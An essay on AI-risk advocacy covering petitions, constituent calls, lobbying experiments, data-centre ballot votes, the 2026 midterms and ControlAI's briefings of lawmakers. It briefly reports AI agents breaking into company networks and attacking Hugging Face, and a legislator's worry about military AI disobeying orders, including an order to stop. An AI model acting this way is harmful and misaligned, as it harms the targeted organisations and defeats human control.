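An open letter is meant to show politicians and journalists that many people, or the right people, hold a view. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, runs the best-known ones. Its March 2023 letter asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and none of the leading companies did. The institute's *Protect what's human* credits the letter with starting a global discussion of AI safety. The letter may have helped, but ChatGPT had come out less than four months earlier, and people would have been discussing AI anyway.

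The institute counts its own signatures, and its published figures are inconsistent. Its website gives the 2023 letter 31,810 signatories in one place and more than 33,000 in another, and it puts the readership of its newsletter at both 40,000 and 70,000. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a printout for citizens who visit legislators, says a more recent letter, the Statement on Superintelligence, has over 136,000 signatures. That number presumably comes from the institute too. None of these totals is large compared with a national electorate. The letters' influence comes mostly from their best-known signatories, since a minister may be surprised that Geoffrey Hinton signed but will not be surprised that another member of the public did.

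Most petitions gain little support, which matters for a listener who would rather start one than sign one. For *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million petitions from Change.org and found that only 28% reached ten signatures. In 2023 Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description, releasing it in the United States, Britain and Canada ten weeks before Australia. To find out whether better writing would help, Corpus and colleagues compared how petitions changed in the first three countries with how they changed in Australia over those weeks.

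Access to the tool lengthened the median petition from 110 words to about 165 and made petitions more alike. People who rated samples found the petitions written with access to the tool better written and more persuasive. Yet the share that reached ten signatures fell by 4.7 percentage points, and the share that drew a comment within a month did not change significantly. Ten signatures is a low threshold, and reaching it doesn't mean that a council or company did what the petition asked. But the result suggests that most petitions need something other than better writing. Someone with an hour to spare would probably do better to share an existing petition with people they know than to write another one.

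Signing also adds a person to a mailing list, which may matter more than the signature. The Future of Life Institute sends subscribers "action alerts" when it thinks a decision is close. It says thousands of people signed letters or posted their stories in 2024 while a California bill on AI risks was undecided. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it despite this support.

### Writing and calling

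ControlAI's contact form covers emails, letters and phone calls. Its companion service, MicroCommit, gives people a task of about five minutes each week. Experiments on contacting legislators support a more modest claim than ControlAI's statement to visitors that every call, email and letter "makes a massive difference".

Daniel Bergan, a political communication researcher at Michigan State University, ran one of the first experiments on grassroots lobbying, testing an email campaign aimed at state legislators in New Hampshire. He called the effect "substantial" in a passage reproduced in Better Democracy NZ's *Does grassroots lobbying work* (2009). His next experiment is more useful to advocates because it varied the amount of contact.

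In 2011, Michigan's legislature considered a bill requiring every public school to adopt a policy against bullying. In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) randomly assigned some legislators to receive calls from their own constituents and others to receive none. The campaign aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator over two weeks. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and offered to connect them immediately to their legislator's office. Those who agreed only had to give their name and ask for a yes vote. Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. Across all 148 Michigan legislators, an effect of that size would be about 18 votes.

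In the experiment, 65 calls had no measurably greater effect than 22, which does not support the idea that every call counts. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggests that a small handful of calls may be enough because state legislators hear so little about most issues. He may be right, but the lowest target tested was 22 calls, so nobody knows what a handful, or a single call, would have done.

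Other research also suggests that the number of messages matters less than campaigners hope. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* notes that sending another email now takes almost no effort, so receiving many emails no longer shows that constituents care. In its survey of state legislators, more messages did not change their responsiveness on prominent issues and reduced it on less prominent ones. It proposes that legislators rely instead on whether they trust the source. *Turning Out the Grassroots* draws on interviews with 21 environmental activists, lobbyists and legislative staff, and with 22 interns in a state capitol. It finds that emails from the public are modestly effective only under rare conditions, while personal contact by phone or face to face still matters.

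Surveys and interviews rely on legislators and their staff to report what influences them, and few would admit that a form letter changed their mind. Still, personalizing a letter takes little effort. A listener can use ControlAI's form to find the right address, then replace the form's text with three or four sentences of their own saying where they live, why they care and what they want the representative to do. Asking a chatbot to rewrite the letter could undo the benefit if it makes letters more alike, as it did with petitions.

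### Meeting a representative

A meeting takes a constituent far more effort than an email, and part of its value is that the effort shows they are serious. Volunteers have begun to train each other for these visits. One programme, Democracy in Practice, teaches citizens to talk to legislators about extinction risk. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* sets out a 30-minute visit, with two minutes for introductions, five for the experts who are worried, seven for how AI works, eight for solutions, and the last eight for questions and the request. The visitor can ask the legislator to seek a classified briefing on AI risks, or to back a prohibition on superintelligence or an international treaty.

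Some of the sheet's advice is good, such as admitting ignorance and asking for introductions to colleagues, but some of its factual claims would damage a visitor's credibility. It tells people to reply to sceptics that experts put the risk at 10–50% and that "even the floor is 10%". The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey said 5%. A legislative aide who knows that figure will wonder what else on the sheet is wrong, so a visitor who wants the aide's trust should leave the line out.

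Most of the meeting in this plan also goes to providing information, and the best evidence on doing that is discouraging. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In the first, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed legislators in person about bills he knew well. He was unpaid but better connected than most citizens, and he met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. Legislators co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills he was assigned to explain to them, compared with 16.3% in the control group. The difference is too small to show that he did harm, and with only 96 pairs of legislators and bills, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few percentage points.

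The same information worked better when a member of the legislature's own staff presented it. The staffer briefed a different group of legislators, who co-sponsored 26.7% of the bills. Part of that advantage was luck, because the staffer happened to draw more popular bills. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues put the effect at about four points.

In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators research on education funding and asked them to post a message of support on Twitter, but almost none did. In the second experiment, the percentages work out to six posts from the control group and three from legislators who received the research. In the fourth, nobody in either group posted.

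### Why the results differ, and what they imply for a vote on AI

Bergan and Cole's callers could vote in the legislator's next election, while the veteran and the college lobbyists mostly could not. The callers told legislators what some of their constituents wanted, whereas the lobbyists explained what a policy would do. Legislators may discount an explanation from someone with a stake in the outcome, which would explain why the staffer succeeded with the same material. Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan in which calls from an interest group's employee had no effect on state legislators, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents had an effect.

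The studies also measured different outcomes. Michigan legislators had to vote on the bill, so a slight preference could decide their vote. Legislators don't have to co-sponsor a bill or post about it, so one who mildly favours it can do nothing. The null results are therefore weak evidence against asking constituents to call before a vote, but better evidence against sending a citizen to deliver a technical lecture. A nurse who visits her representative for half an hour should spend most of the meeting speaking as a constituent with a specific request, and should make that request in the first ten minutes in case the meeting ends early.

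It is hard to say how much of the 12-point effect would carry over to a national vote on AI. Bergan expects calls to have less influence on issues that are more publicised and more partisan than school bullying was. A member of the US House also represents roughly 760,000 people, compared with about 90,000 for a member of Michigan's lower house, so 22 calls are easier to overlook. A bill to ban superintelligence would attract heavy lobbying and probably instructions from party leaders. An obscure amendment requiring companies to report AI accidents might not, so a few dozen calls about it could matter about as much as they did in Michigan.

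The Michigan callers could also mention a bill with an upcoming vote. Much of the contact that AI campaigners ask for happens when no vote is near. It may still make an office aware of the subject, but none of these experiments measured that. An advocate with a list of willing callers should save some of them for the two weeks before a decision.

### Talking to people and joining a group

MIRI asks nearly everyone to talk to other people about AI risk, though the doorstep study mentioned earlier suggests that one conversation shifts attitudes only slightly. Changing attitudes may also be the wrong goal, because most Americans already tell pollsters that AI could get out of control. Someone who spends ten minutes persuading a colleague may be arguing for something the colleague already half believes.

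Asking the colleague to do something may be a better use of the time. *How non-partisan campaigns can rally the troops* reports a large field experiment that Baron, Foos and colleagues ran with a campaign's email list during Britain's arguments over Brexit. The emails got supporters to lobby their members of parliament, and receiving an email mattered more than its message. The people on the list had already chosen a side, so the result is weak evidence about strangers, but it suggests that many sympathetic people are waiting to be asked. Michael Trazzi, who held a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, similarly describes the task in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* as less to convince people than to tell them they have a voice.

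Some groups exist partly to make these requests regularly. Humans in Control, an American organisation that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, wants to make safeguards on AI a serious issue in the 2028 presidential election. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, has run it since August. Paid staff train volunteers, who then recruit and lead their own teams. The organisation concentrates on states that vote early in the presidential primaries, because candidates there meet ordinary voters and may not have settled their views. It planned a national day of presentations, called "AI Reality Check", for 14 November 2026.

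Humans in Control has formed teams and given talks in several states, but it says it is too early to judge whether volunteers will stay and take on responsibility. Its plan also depends on timing, since it hopes that whoever wins in 2028 will act in early 2029 and that a verifiable international agreement will follow. A listener who thinks superintelligence could arrive before then would do better to work on decisions that the present government will make. Someone who expects it in the 2030s has less reason to object to the plan's timing. In either case, the group is looking for people who can give time regularly and run a project, so it suits a retired teacher better than someone who has only a few minutes to spare.

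### Marching in London and voting in Ohio

On 28 February 2026 campaigners marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. According to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), the coalition behind the march wanted a global pause on frontier research, stronger safeguards, and citizens' assemblies on AI whose decisions would bind the government. Protests about AI have tended to be small. According to Transformer, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". But the march's main difficulty was that nobody in those offices or in the British government could order a global pause, and there has been none.

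A march can still attract attention and new members. Rogers, Özden and colleagues at Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, examined what happened after animal-rights activists disrupted the Grand National horse race in 2023. More than 400 articles mentioned the group in a single day, and sign-ups and donations rose sharply. People who had heard more about the protest thought more about animal welfare, but they also became less likely to agree that society needs to change how it treats animals. This decline occurred among people who were already unsympathetic, and they far outnumbered the sympathetic. The study compares people who noticed the protest with people who didn't, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern. The protest was also an illegal disruption of a popular event, and a lawful march past an office building would probably annoy fewer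 people and get less coverage.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. The side that wanted limits won 40 of them. According to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a requirement to review large developments. Engadget's election-night tally, in *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, used a different total of 45 measures, five of which did not yet have results.

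Few of the votes were close. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that 80% of voters in Trenton backed a ban on data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts of electricity, and that 87% in Perry approved restrictions. Barry Blankenship started a residents' group in Trenton after developers proposed two projects near his home. A statewide coalition of lawyers and residents helped more than a dozen communities draft their measures. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes many of the measures as targeted, with some applying only above a certain size or for a period such as 180 days. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), which is sceptical of the opposition, notes that 21 of the measures were in Ohio. The Ohio margins reflect opinion only in Ohio towns, and the towns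 that held votes may have been the angriest.

#### Why the town had more leverage

Trenton's residents voted on a matter their city had the legal power to decide, and a yes vote changed the city's charter. They didn't need to persuade a minister who would then have to persuade a company or another government.

Their numbers also mattered more in a small electorate. Suppose 20 volunteers each bring ten neighbours to the polls. Those 200 votes are 5% of the total in a town where 4,000 people vote, and less than 0.1% in a congressional district where 300,000 do. When 80% of a town already agrees, 200 extra votes don't change the result, and most of the influence belongs to the few people who draft a measure and get it onto the ballot. In Ohio, the coalition is collecting signatures to put a statewide ban on large data centres to a vote. Enough valid signatures would force the state to hold that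 vote, whereas an open letter can't force any action, however many people sign it.

For someone who wants to use this leverage against AI risk, the easiest decision to win may be the wrong one. A company that can't build in Trenton can build somewhere else. The Cato Institute points to a $15 billion expansion by Google in Malaysia, although that doesn't prove that American votes drove the investment abroad. WVXU counts more than 200 data centres planned or under construction in Ohio and expects those with permits to go ahead largely as planned. The National Law Review adds that state law often protects approved projects, and that new limits may make existing data centres more valuable by protecting them from competition. Many data centres are also used for work unrelated to frontier AI, such as streaming films.

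Local limits could slow AI development if enough places adopted them to make computing power scarce and expensive. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) lists further votes in Arkansas and North Dakota in December. But companies can build wherever data centers are still allowed, so a campaign to limit computing power needs nearly every place to refuse them. That amounts to asking for a national or international rule, and the campaign's members have no more leverage to get one than the London marchers.

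The stronger argument for joining a local campaign is that it gives people practice at winning and gives politicians a reason to look critically at AI companies. It is uncertain whether those people would go on to work on loss of control, since most joined over bills, water or noise. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by people with a poor understanding of the problem, citing arguments about data centres' water use as an example. A listener who dislikes a proposed data centre for local reasons has good grounds to oppose it, but an advocate shouldn't tell them that doing so prevents a catastrophe.

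### Voting

A voter can help replace a representative or frighten one into changing position, and the second may happen more often. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both grew more sceptical of data centres as the November elections approached, in which Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic candidates, took their shift as a sign of public pressure, though he said at the event Mills covered that he hadn't seen the governors' internal polls.

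Polls from that election appear to contradict each other about how much AI mattered. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told the same event that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. Yet Engadget cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. NBC and CBS have shared an exit poll for years, so both reports probably describe the same finding.

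Most of the gap must come from differences in the questions. Cygnal's figure appears to count only people who put AI first, while people answering the exit poll could call any number of issues major. A candidate can learn from the exit poll that criticising data centres will please a majority, and from Cygnal's poll that hardly anyone will vote for her because of it. Neither poll separates concern about AI risk from worries about bills or jobs.

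The candidates' results are no easier to interpret. Public First, a political funding group that wants stricter regulation and is partly funded by Anthropic, supported 17 candidates for Congress, and ten won. Leading the Future, which technology investors fund to oppose strict rules, supported 48 candidates, and 41 won, with two races still uncalled, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future's record looks better largely because many of its candidates held safe seats. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost the Democratic primary there in which the two groups fought most directly, after Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

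The side backed by AI and cryptocurrency money did badly in closer contests, losing nine of the twelve competitive races called by the following morning (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). One of the winners was Sherrod Brown, who had made opposition to data centres central to his Senate campaign in Ohio. But Brown might have won without mentioning data centres, and the wider results shouldn't be credited to AI as an issue either. The president's party usually loses such elections, and the cost of living and the war in Iran had angered voters (The Straits Times, *US midterms*).

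Asking someone to vote based on candidates' AI positions makes most sense where the race is close, the candidates differ on AI and the voter doesn't care much more about another issue. Primaries can meet these conditions better than general elections, because candidates of the same party agree on most other issues. Voters should also tell the campaign that AI is the reason for their vote, because a candidate who doesn't know why they gained a vote has no reason to change anything.

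### A nurse with 20 minutes a week

Suppose a nurse lives in a closely contested US congressional district and can spare 20 minutes a week. She doesn't have time to lead a team for Humans in Control or spend a day at a march. In the first week, she looks up what her representative has said about AI. In the second, she calls the office, gives her name and address, and asks what the government would do if a company lost control of an AI system. Then she sends a short email in her own words to confirm the question.

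The smallest number of calls that Bergan and Cole aimed for was 22, and hers is one. Her time in the following weeks may therefore be best spent finding 21 other people who live in the district and would each call when a relevant vote approaches. She can ask one colleague a week. If half of them agree, she will have her 21 after 42 weeks, having spent 14 hours. Some will forget to call, so she should keep asking after that or expect a smaller group. The remaining three hours or so cover her own calls, a message to everyone when a vote is near and a comparison of the candidates before the next primary.

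The close race helps her more as a voter than as a caller. Bergan found no sign that calls worked better on legislators in competitive districts. But if the last winner's margin was 2,000 votes, her group of 22 equals about 1% of that margin, and the campaign has some reason to listen if they all say that AI will affect their vote.

If the same nurse lived in a safe British seat, where the MP won by 15,000 votes, her group would be 0.15% of that margin, and no candidate would worry about losing them. British MPs also vote with their party almost all the time, so asking hers to rebel over AI would probably be a waste. She should ask for something the party would not forbid, such as forwarding her letter to the responsible minister and sending her the reply. Most MPs also hold regular surgeries, where constituents can raise problems in person, and a ten-minute appointment would fit into her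 week if the office is nearby.

She may also have colleagues who live in a neighbouring marginal seat. Asking them to write to their MP takes no longer than asking someone in her own constituency, and their MP has more to fear from a few hundred annoyed voters. If she already supports the party that always wins her seat, she could join it and vote when local members choose their next candidate. Membership costs money and the chance may not come for years, but in a safe seat her vote is most likely to count in that contest.

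## Requests for lawmakers and their staff

An MP who receives the nurse's letter has powers that she lacks. He can amend a bill, propose a law, or ask a minister a question that the minister has to answer. If an advocate persuades him, fewer other people have to act before anything changes.

Lawmakers have little time to learn about AI and few staff to learn about it for them. British MPs typically employ three to five staff, many of whom mostly handle constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none, according to García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Lawmakers must also be able to defend a position in their own words. Unlike a private citizen, who can sign a letter because a friend made a good argument, an MP who signs one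 may have to explain it to a reporter the next morning.

### Forty-five minutes with a parliamentarian

Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, briefed more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the Lords, and the rest belonged to devolved legislatures. Around 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot.

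She first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow. She then wrote to others without an introduction, and more of them accepted than she had expected. If nobody replied, she kept writing, because she assumed silence usually meant a full inbox. She reported that nobody got angry and that some thanked her for persisting.

García Martínez opens her briefing by handing the lawmaker the CAIS statement and letting them read the list of signatories. An adviser from a small non-profit who просто says that AI could cause extinction is immediately asked to prove it. When some reply that company bosses exaggerate the danger to attract investment, she answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. Advocates disagree about whether to open with extinction, though even *Extinction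 risk is not the right first sentence* credits ControlAI with winning over more than a hundred parliamentarians that way.

The explanations that follow have to be short enough for the lawmaker to repeat. One is "AI is grown, not built". Another compares AI with bridges and medicines, whose makers must first show that they are safe, although she warns that a lawmaker may then want to talk about bridges instead. She also brings newspaper articles, which lawmakers often ask to keep, and a poll that ControlAI ran with YouGov, in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.

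Some lawmakers' objections rest on unstated assumptions. One parliamentarian told her that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop the project, because that is a board's job. She suggests asking in reply whether boards always prevent harm, since more evidence about AI would not have answered his objection.

García Martínez then makes one request, that the lawmaker publicly support ControlAI's campaign statement. Before leaving, she asks which colleague might be interested and, if that person is hard to reach, asks for an introduction. She met aides without their employers eight times, and she tries out new arguments on them because they ask more questions and admit when they haven't understood.

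Parliamentarians rarely tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time, so she gives little weight to their compliments. She counts a meeting as a success when they back the campaign, introduce a colleague or offer to sponsor an event in Parliament. Each of these takes effort or carries some risk for the lawmaker. A sponsor, for example, lends their name to the event and may have to answer for what the speakers say. An advocate with fewer meetings can apply the same test by checking what each lawmaker has done a month later and recording a no if they have done nothing, however warm the conversation was.

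### What "one in three" measures

About one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met agreed to support the campaign publicly, after people had told ControlAI that no lawmaker would sign such strong wording. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a forum post by lgonza and a co-author, reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster. It reports a success rate of 48.5% among politicians who did not already support the campaign when they came to a meeting.

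Neither rate predicts what an ordinary MP would do, because people who give 45 minutes to a stranger who wants to discuss AI are probably more curious or worried about it than those who ignore the email. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that the British campaign began by contacting all lawmakers, and the 125 who signed are about 8.9% of all British parliamentarians. A volunteer who plans to approach 30 of them should therefore expect about three supporters rather than ten. Even three may be optimistic, since ControlAI had roughly three full-time advisers working on this for 16 months.

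The apparent improvement from a third to a half is also hard to interpret. The advisers may have got better with practice, news about AI may have helped, or lawmakers who hesitated in 2025 may have signed after a reminder. The later figure leaves out politicians who were supporters before they met ControlAI, and García Martínez doesn't mention making the same adjustment.

The more serious weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Without one, the veteran's briefings that Camp and colleagues studied could have looked modestly successful. In ControlAI's favour, lgonza could find only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before the campaign began, and few British lawmakers would have produced such a statement unprompted. But some signed by email without a briefing, so it is unclear how much a 45-minute briefing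 adds to a request to sign. ControlAI could find out by randomly choosing which lawmakers to invite to a briefing and which to send only the statement and a request to sign it.

Nearly all these figures come from ControlAI. Some of its staff founded Torchbearer Community, to which lgonza and the co-author belong, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft before publication. The two writers disclose these ties and invite criticism. Outsiders can check the names of supporters that ControlAI publishes, but not how many lawmakers refused.

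Signing the statement is also less demanding than it looks. The statement says that experts have called extinction from AI a global priority and that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and it urges the UK to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation" on the most powerful systems. A Labour MP who signs it is asking a Labour government to keep its word. ControlAI wants a ban, but the statement doesn't mention one. lgonza rates the request as demanding because the subject is technical and the position somewhat controversial. It does seem demanding compared with joining a parliamentary interest group, but much less so compared with voting against one's party.

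### From a signature to a bill

Miotti argues that countries won't accept the burdens of preventing superintelligence until the people in charge understand the danger. Public support from lawmakers is supposed to help by showing each of them that others share the concern. Once enough lawmakers have declared their support, governments can pass bans and negotiate treaties. A lawmaker who has taken a public position may also find it awkward to oppose a measure that follows from it.

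Some British supporters have done more than sign. lgonza credits the briefings with 20 public statements about extinction risk and two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. In March ControlAI helped Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, draft an amendment that would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it. ControlAI had also written a bill to prohibit superintelligence and was looking for an MP to introduce it, which Sobel did on 8 September (Mondaq, 2026, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*). Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

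The government declined to back the bill and has also rejected an emergency "kill switch". Private members' bills, which MPs introduce without the government, rarely become law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would make little progress after the second reading scheduled for 13 November. The campaign has put a ban on Parliament's agenda in under two years but has not changed the law.

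It is too early to say whether the signatures made the later steps easier. John McDonnell, another Labour MP, signed the statement, co-sponsored the amendment and then signed the letter to Burnham, which is the sequence Miotti's theory predicts. But the lawmakers who were most worried from the start would probably have gone furthest anyway. The letter also followed a summer in which AI agents broke into companies' networks, which could have moved lawmakers who had never heard of ControlAI.

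Better evidence would come from lawmakers who had never mentioned AI before they signed. If ControlAI published the date of each signature, a researcher could compare their later speeches, questions and votes with those of similar colleagues who didn't sign. A vote where party leaders had told members how to vote would be even better evidence. About half of the 93 Westminster signatories are MPs, and nobody yet knows how many would defy their party over a shutdown power.

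Evidence from earlier campaigns is mixed. In the 2000s, 412 MPs signed a motion supporting Friends of the Earth's call for a climate law, which required almost nothing of them, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. That campaign also had about 200,000 letter-writers and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, so the Act can't be credited to the signatures alone. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak, but only 49 after the 2024 election. A cross-party list of supporters, like ControlAI's, should survive a change of government better, though it will still lose members who lose their seats.

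In the United States, ControlAI has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, most of them aides. By May 2026, its small American team had met 18 members, as well as staff at more than 90 offices, according to lgonza. These figures count briefings rather than supporters, so they can't be used to calculate an American equivalent of the one-in-three rate.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills that would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department was running. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti describes a different draft that ControlAI had shown to offices in both parties, which would let other AI development continue. This difference is a reason not to assume that ControlAI's briefings led to the bills.

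### Requests that fit the office

A lawmaker who won't endorse a ban may still take some other action within their power that week. The available actions depend mostly on the post they hold.

#### Backbenchers and ordinary members

A backbencher (an MP with no post in government or in the opposition's leadership) can send a minister a written question, which an advocate can draft in a few minutes. The MP could ask, for example, whether the government has the legal power to make a data centre disconnect an AI system. The answer goes on the public record, and a "no" gives the MP a reason to support an amendment like Sobel's. Speaking in a debate takes more effort, co-sponsoring an amendment takes more still, and introducing a bill takes the most.

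Peers don't face voters, so they can say more than elected lawmakers. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath argued for a pause in his own words, citing the head of MI5 and the government's AI Security Institute. An article like his is better evidence of understanding than a signature, because he had to construct the argument.

Members of the US Congress who don't chair a committee can still put pressure on their leaders. In September, ten House members from both parties urged the leadership to speed up bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. An advocate can ask a member to join such a group even if the member hasn't decided which bill they prefer.

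#### Committee members

Committees can question companies directly. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October, as IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports. An advocate with technical knowledge can suggest questions that are hard to evade, such as "On what date did an employee first notice the problem?"

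Committee members can also rewrite bills. By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let a federal agency limit how fast their systems' capabilities grow. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim considers its biggest problem. An advocate could ask a committee member to push for six months instead, a request that is easy for an aide to remember and that the member can defend.

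Advocates should settle their own position before making a request. Miotti holds that slowing progress toward superintelligence does nothing about the danger of extinction, and ControlAI refuses to support measures that don't address that danger, such as a moratorium on data centres. Someone who agrees with him might regard the SAFE AI Act's shorter delay as a distraction, while someone who expects no ban in the next few years would see it as the best request available.

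#### Ministers

A British minister can't campaign for a bill that the government opposes without resigning, so asking for an endorsement is usually pointless. But a minister can order an exercise within their department to test how officials would respond to an AI emergency, or ask for the subject to go on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Meetings with ministers are hard to get. From late 2024 to late 2025, British ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings on AI with the industry and about one with ControlAI, by lgonza's count. A letter through an MP or a conversation with one of the minister's officials is a more realistic start than a meeting with the minister.

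A minister's strong warning about AI does not guarantee legislation. In early 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". García Martínez quotes him to reassure lawmakers that the concern is respectable. Yet by autumn 2026 the comprehensive AI bill that his party's government had promised had not appeared.

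#### Devolved, state and local legislators

Members of the Scottish Parliament can't legislate on national security, but they oversee hospitals, so they can ask whether health boards have rehearsed a month without computers after an AI-driven cyberattack. American state legislators can do more. States can regulate AI companies, and none of the three bills in Congress would override stronger state laws, so it makes sense to ask a legislator in Albany or Sacramento for a binding law.

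The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, went beyond what a city can enforce when it voted 7–0 to ban superintelligence. The mayor, Kerry Thomson, announced that she would veto the measure, saying it didn't specify how the city would identify violations or what authority it had to act on them, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026). Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, conceded that it was unenforceable for now but hoped it would prompt other cities to act. A resolution asking Indiana's members of Congress to support a national ban would have sent the same message without giving the mayor those grounds for a veto. The council could also have set rules for the AI systems the city buys.

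#### Aides

Aides can't vote on bills, but they influence what a lawmaker reads and whom the lawmaker meets. A good request is one an aide can finish the same day, such as passing on a one-page note or naming the person who covers technology in another office. It also helps to ask the aide which sentence in the note the lawmaker could never say in public, so the advocate can rewrite it before the lawmaker sees it. A peer with no staff needs the same note, written clearly enough that it needs no summary.

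### Eight worries in one room

On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the US House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on AI with company executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes members of both parties voicing alarm about very different things. The requests in the last column are suggestions made with hindsight.

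| Member | What they raised | What an advocate could have asked for next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| James Walkinshaw (Democrat, Virginia) | Federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots | A letter asking agencies which AI systems can reach government networks and who can switch them off |
| William Timmons (Republican, South Carolina) | AI pornography that uses real people's likenesses | Support for a narrow bill on that harm, and a later meeting about AI risk |
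| John McGuire (Republican, Virginia) | Military AI refusing to carry out lethal action on moral grounds | A question to the Pentagon about how it tests whether AI obeys orders, including an order to stop |
| Yassamin Ansari (Democrat, Arizona) | AI in the war with Iran, energy use and the climate | A request for a public account of which military decisions AI influenced |
| Dave Min (Democrat, California) | Public upheaval if Congress doesn't prepare | A signature on a letter asking House leaders to schedule AI bills |
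| Maxwell Frost (Democrat, Florida) | Congress failing to act before a disaster | A proposed date and witness list for a formal hearing |
| Eric Burlison (Republican, Missouri) | How districts can attract AI firms | A question to those firms about their plans for accidents |
| Eli Crane (Republican, Arizona) | Whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction" | A classified briefing, and support for safety research funding |

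Only Crane is reported to have asked directly whether AI could destroy its makers. An advocate who assumed from the general alarm that there were eight votes for banning superintelligence would have been badly wrong. McGuire's worry is closer to AI risk than it first appears, because a weapon that doesn't obey its commander is out of control, whatever the cause. Timmons's worry is much further from AI risk, and using it to bring up extinction would probably have looked like a trick.

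Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the lawmakers that he didn't think AI was "going to kill us", but that the federal government should seriously fund research on AI safety. An advocate could have taken that request to Crane the same afternoon, since a Republican can easily defend a request that the panel's sceptic also supports. Panellists also made policy recommendations, but some of their advice, such as urging members to be thoughtful and well informed, gave aides nothing specific to schedule.

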